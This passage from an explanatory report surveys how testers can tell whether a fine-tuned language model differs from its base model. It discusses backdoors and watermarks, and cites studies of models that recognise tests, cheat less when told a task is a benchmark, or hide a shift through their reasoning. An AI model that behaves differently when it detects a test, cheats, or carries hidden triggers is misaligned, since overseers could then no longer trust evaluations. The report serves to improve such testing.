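The watermark changes how software picks tokens but leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its designers wanted to hide it. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions usually isn't trying to hide the change. In experiments, ordinary fine-tuning has generally been easy to detect, sometimes after a single training step.

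*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) partly supports this objection. It proves that hidden triggers a model learns only from labelled training examples cannot have cryptographic protection against a tester who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Such a tester can run the same training procedure and learn any trigger that the attacker could train into the model.

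The experiments mostly cover small open models that researchers fine-tuned without trying to hide the change. A test that detects shorter answers may still miss a rare trigger. Kaneko's proof does not cover triggers written directly into the weights, and it assumes the tester already has examples of the trigger.

A behavioural test can miss fine-tuning even when nobody tried to hide it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice. He then asked the models questions such as whether they would accept being shut down, and an AI judge classified the answers. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

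The answers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice in its training data grew. Qwen3.5-9B reasons before answering, and until three quarters of the advice was harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy that Kaplan had trained only on correct advice. A change became visible at 90%. Yet readings of the model's internal activity shifted steadily throughout. Its answers also shifted steadily when Kaplan switched the reasoning off, so a few hundred tokens of reasoning had been enough to hide most of the shift.

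Passing an equivalence test with reasoning on does not rule out differences that appear when an operator turns reasoning off, so a tester should compare the models in both modes if the endpoint allows it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If a changed behaviour appears only on prompts that do not look like tests, sending more prompts that do will not reveal it.

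In some tests, models often mention in their reasoning that they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied whether six models respected warnings during programming tasks. Depending on the model, they mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use.

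Other tests produce far lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports an extremely low rate. A tester therefore cannot assume that a rate measured on one set of prompts applies to another.

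A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major developers did better than that developer's older ones. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's figures, based on its models' internal activity, that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect.

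It is not obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions.

Other evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), some studies found that evaluation awareness changes safety-related behaviour. Another found that adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

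Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can still be informative if both react to a test in the same way. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use. But if only one model in the pair reacts to the test, the comparison may make the two look more or less alike than they are.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small experiment on two successive Claude models. peralice measured how often each model cheated on a task, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%, so the gap between them doubled from 23 to 46 points. peralice describes these results as very tentative.

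A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can hide a difference completely. Suppose a base model cheats 7% of the time in both tests and real use, while its fine-tuned version cheats 34% of the time in real use but only 7% in tests it can recognise. A comparison on those tests would find no difference in cheating. If only the fine-tuned model says it is being tested, that shows the two models differ, but not how much they differ in real use.

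Fine-tuning can make a model behave differently during tests than at other times. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only during tests. The paper also cites evidence that learning about evaluations in training may make models behave more safely even if they never mention a test.

A tester can look for a mismatch by sending both models the same prompts with and without a line that mentions a test. If the gap between the models' responses changes, the line affects at least one of them. If the gap stays the same, the models may still have detected the test both with and without the line.

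Prompts from real conversations are harder to recognise as tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how OpenAI had new models write the next reply in old user conversations. When a problem's frequency changed significantly between versions, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. Agents are harder to test this way because, as OpenAI notes, inconsistencies in simulated tool replies can still reveal the test.

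Kaplan found no sign that test recognition had affected his results, though he could not rule it out. His questions looked like tests, but the most test-like ones showed at least as much change as the others.

### What further access would add

Log-probabilities help a tester detect small shifts on a given prompt with few requests, but they provide no information about other prompts. They would not reveal Christ and colleagues' watermark either, because it acts after the model has computed its probabilities.

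The training data helps a tester decide what to look for. A tester who finds poisonous fish recipes in it knows to ask about fish, and one who finds documents about safety tests knows to check whether the model recognises tests. Outsiders rarely get this access, but in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors that cover training data and saved copies of models, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Even then, the developer may leave some of the data out, and the data does not show what the model learned from it. The experiments on insecure code illustrate this second problem, and Kaplan cites evidence that even harmless data can weaken safety training.

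With both models' weights, a tester can run both on the same machine with the same settings, so differences in serving no longer matter. The tester can also look for internal changes that do not appear in the text, as Kaplan did. If the two sets of weights are identical, the models are exactly equivalent under identical software and settings, so no prompts are needed. After fine-tuning, however, the weights usually differ, and there are far too many possible texts to check. Kaneko's method for recovering a trigger requires examples that the weights do not supply. For certain training methods, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data.

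The weights a developer hands over may not be the ones running behind the endpoint. A tester who trusts the hardware can check this with proof of which weights produced an answer, such as a certificate from a trusted execution environment. This proof does not describe how the model behaves. If the certificate also covers the sampling software and the tester can inspect that software, the provider cannot secretly add a watermark during sampling.
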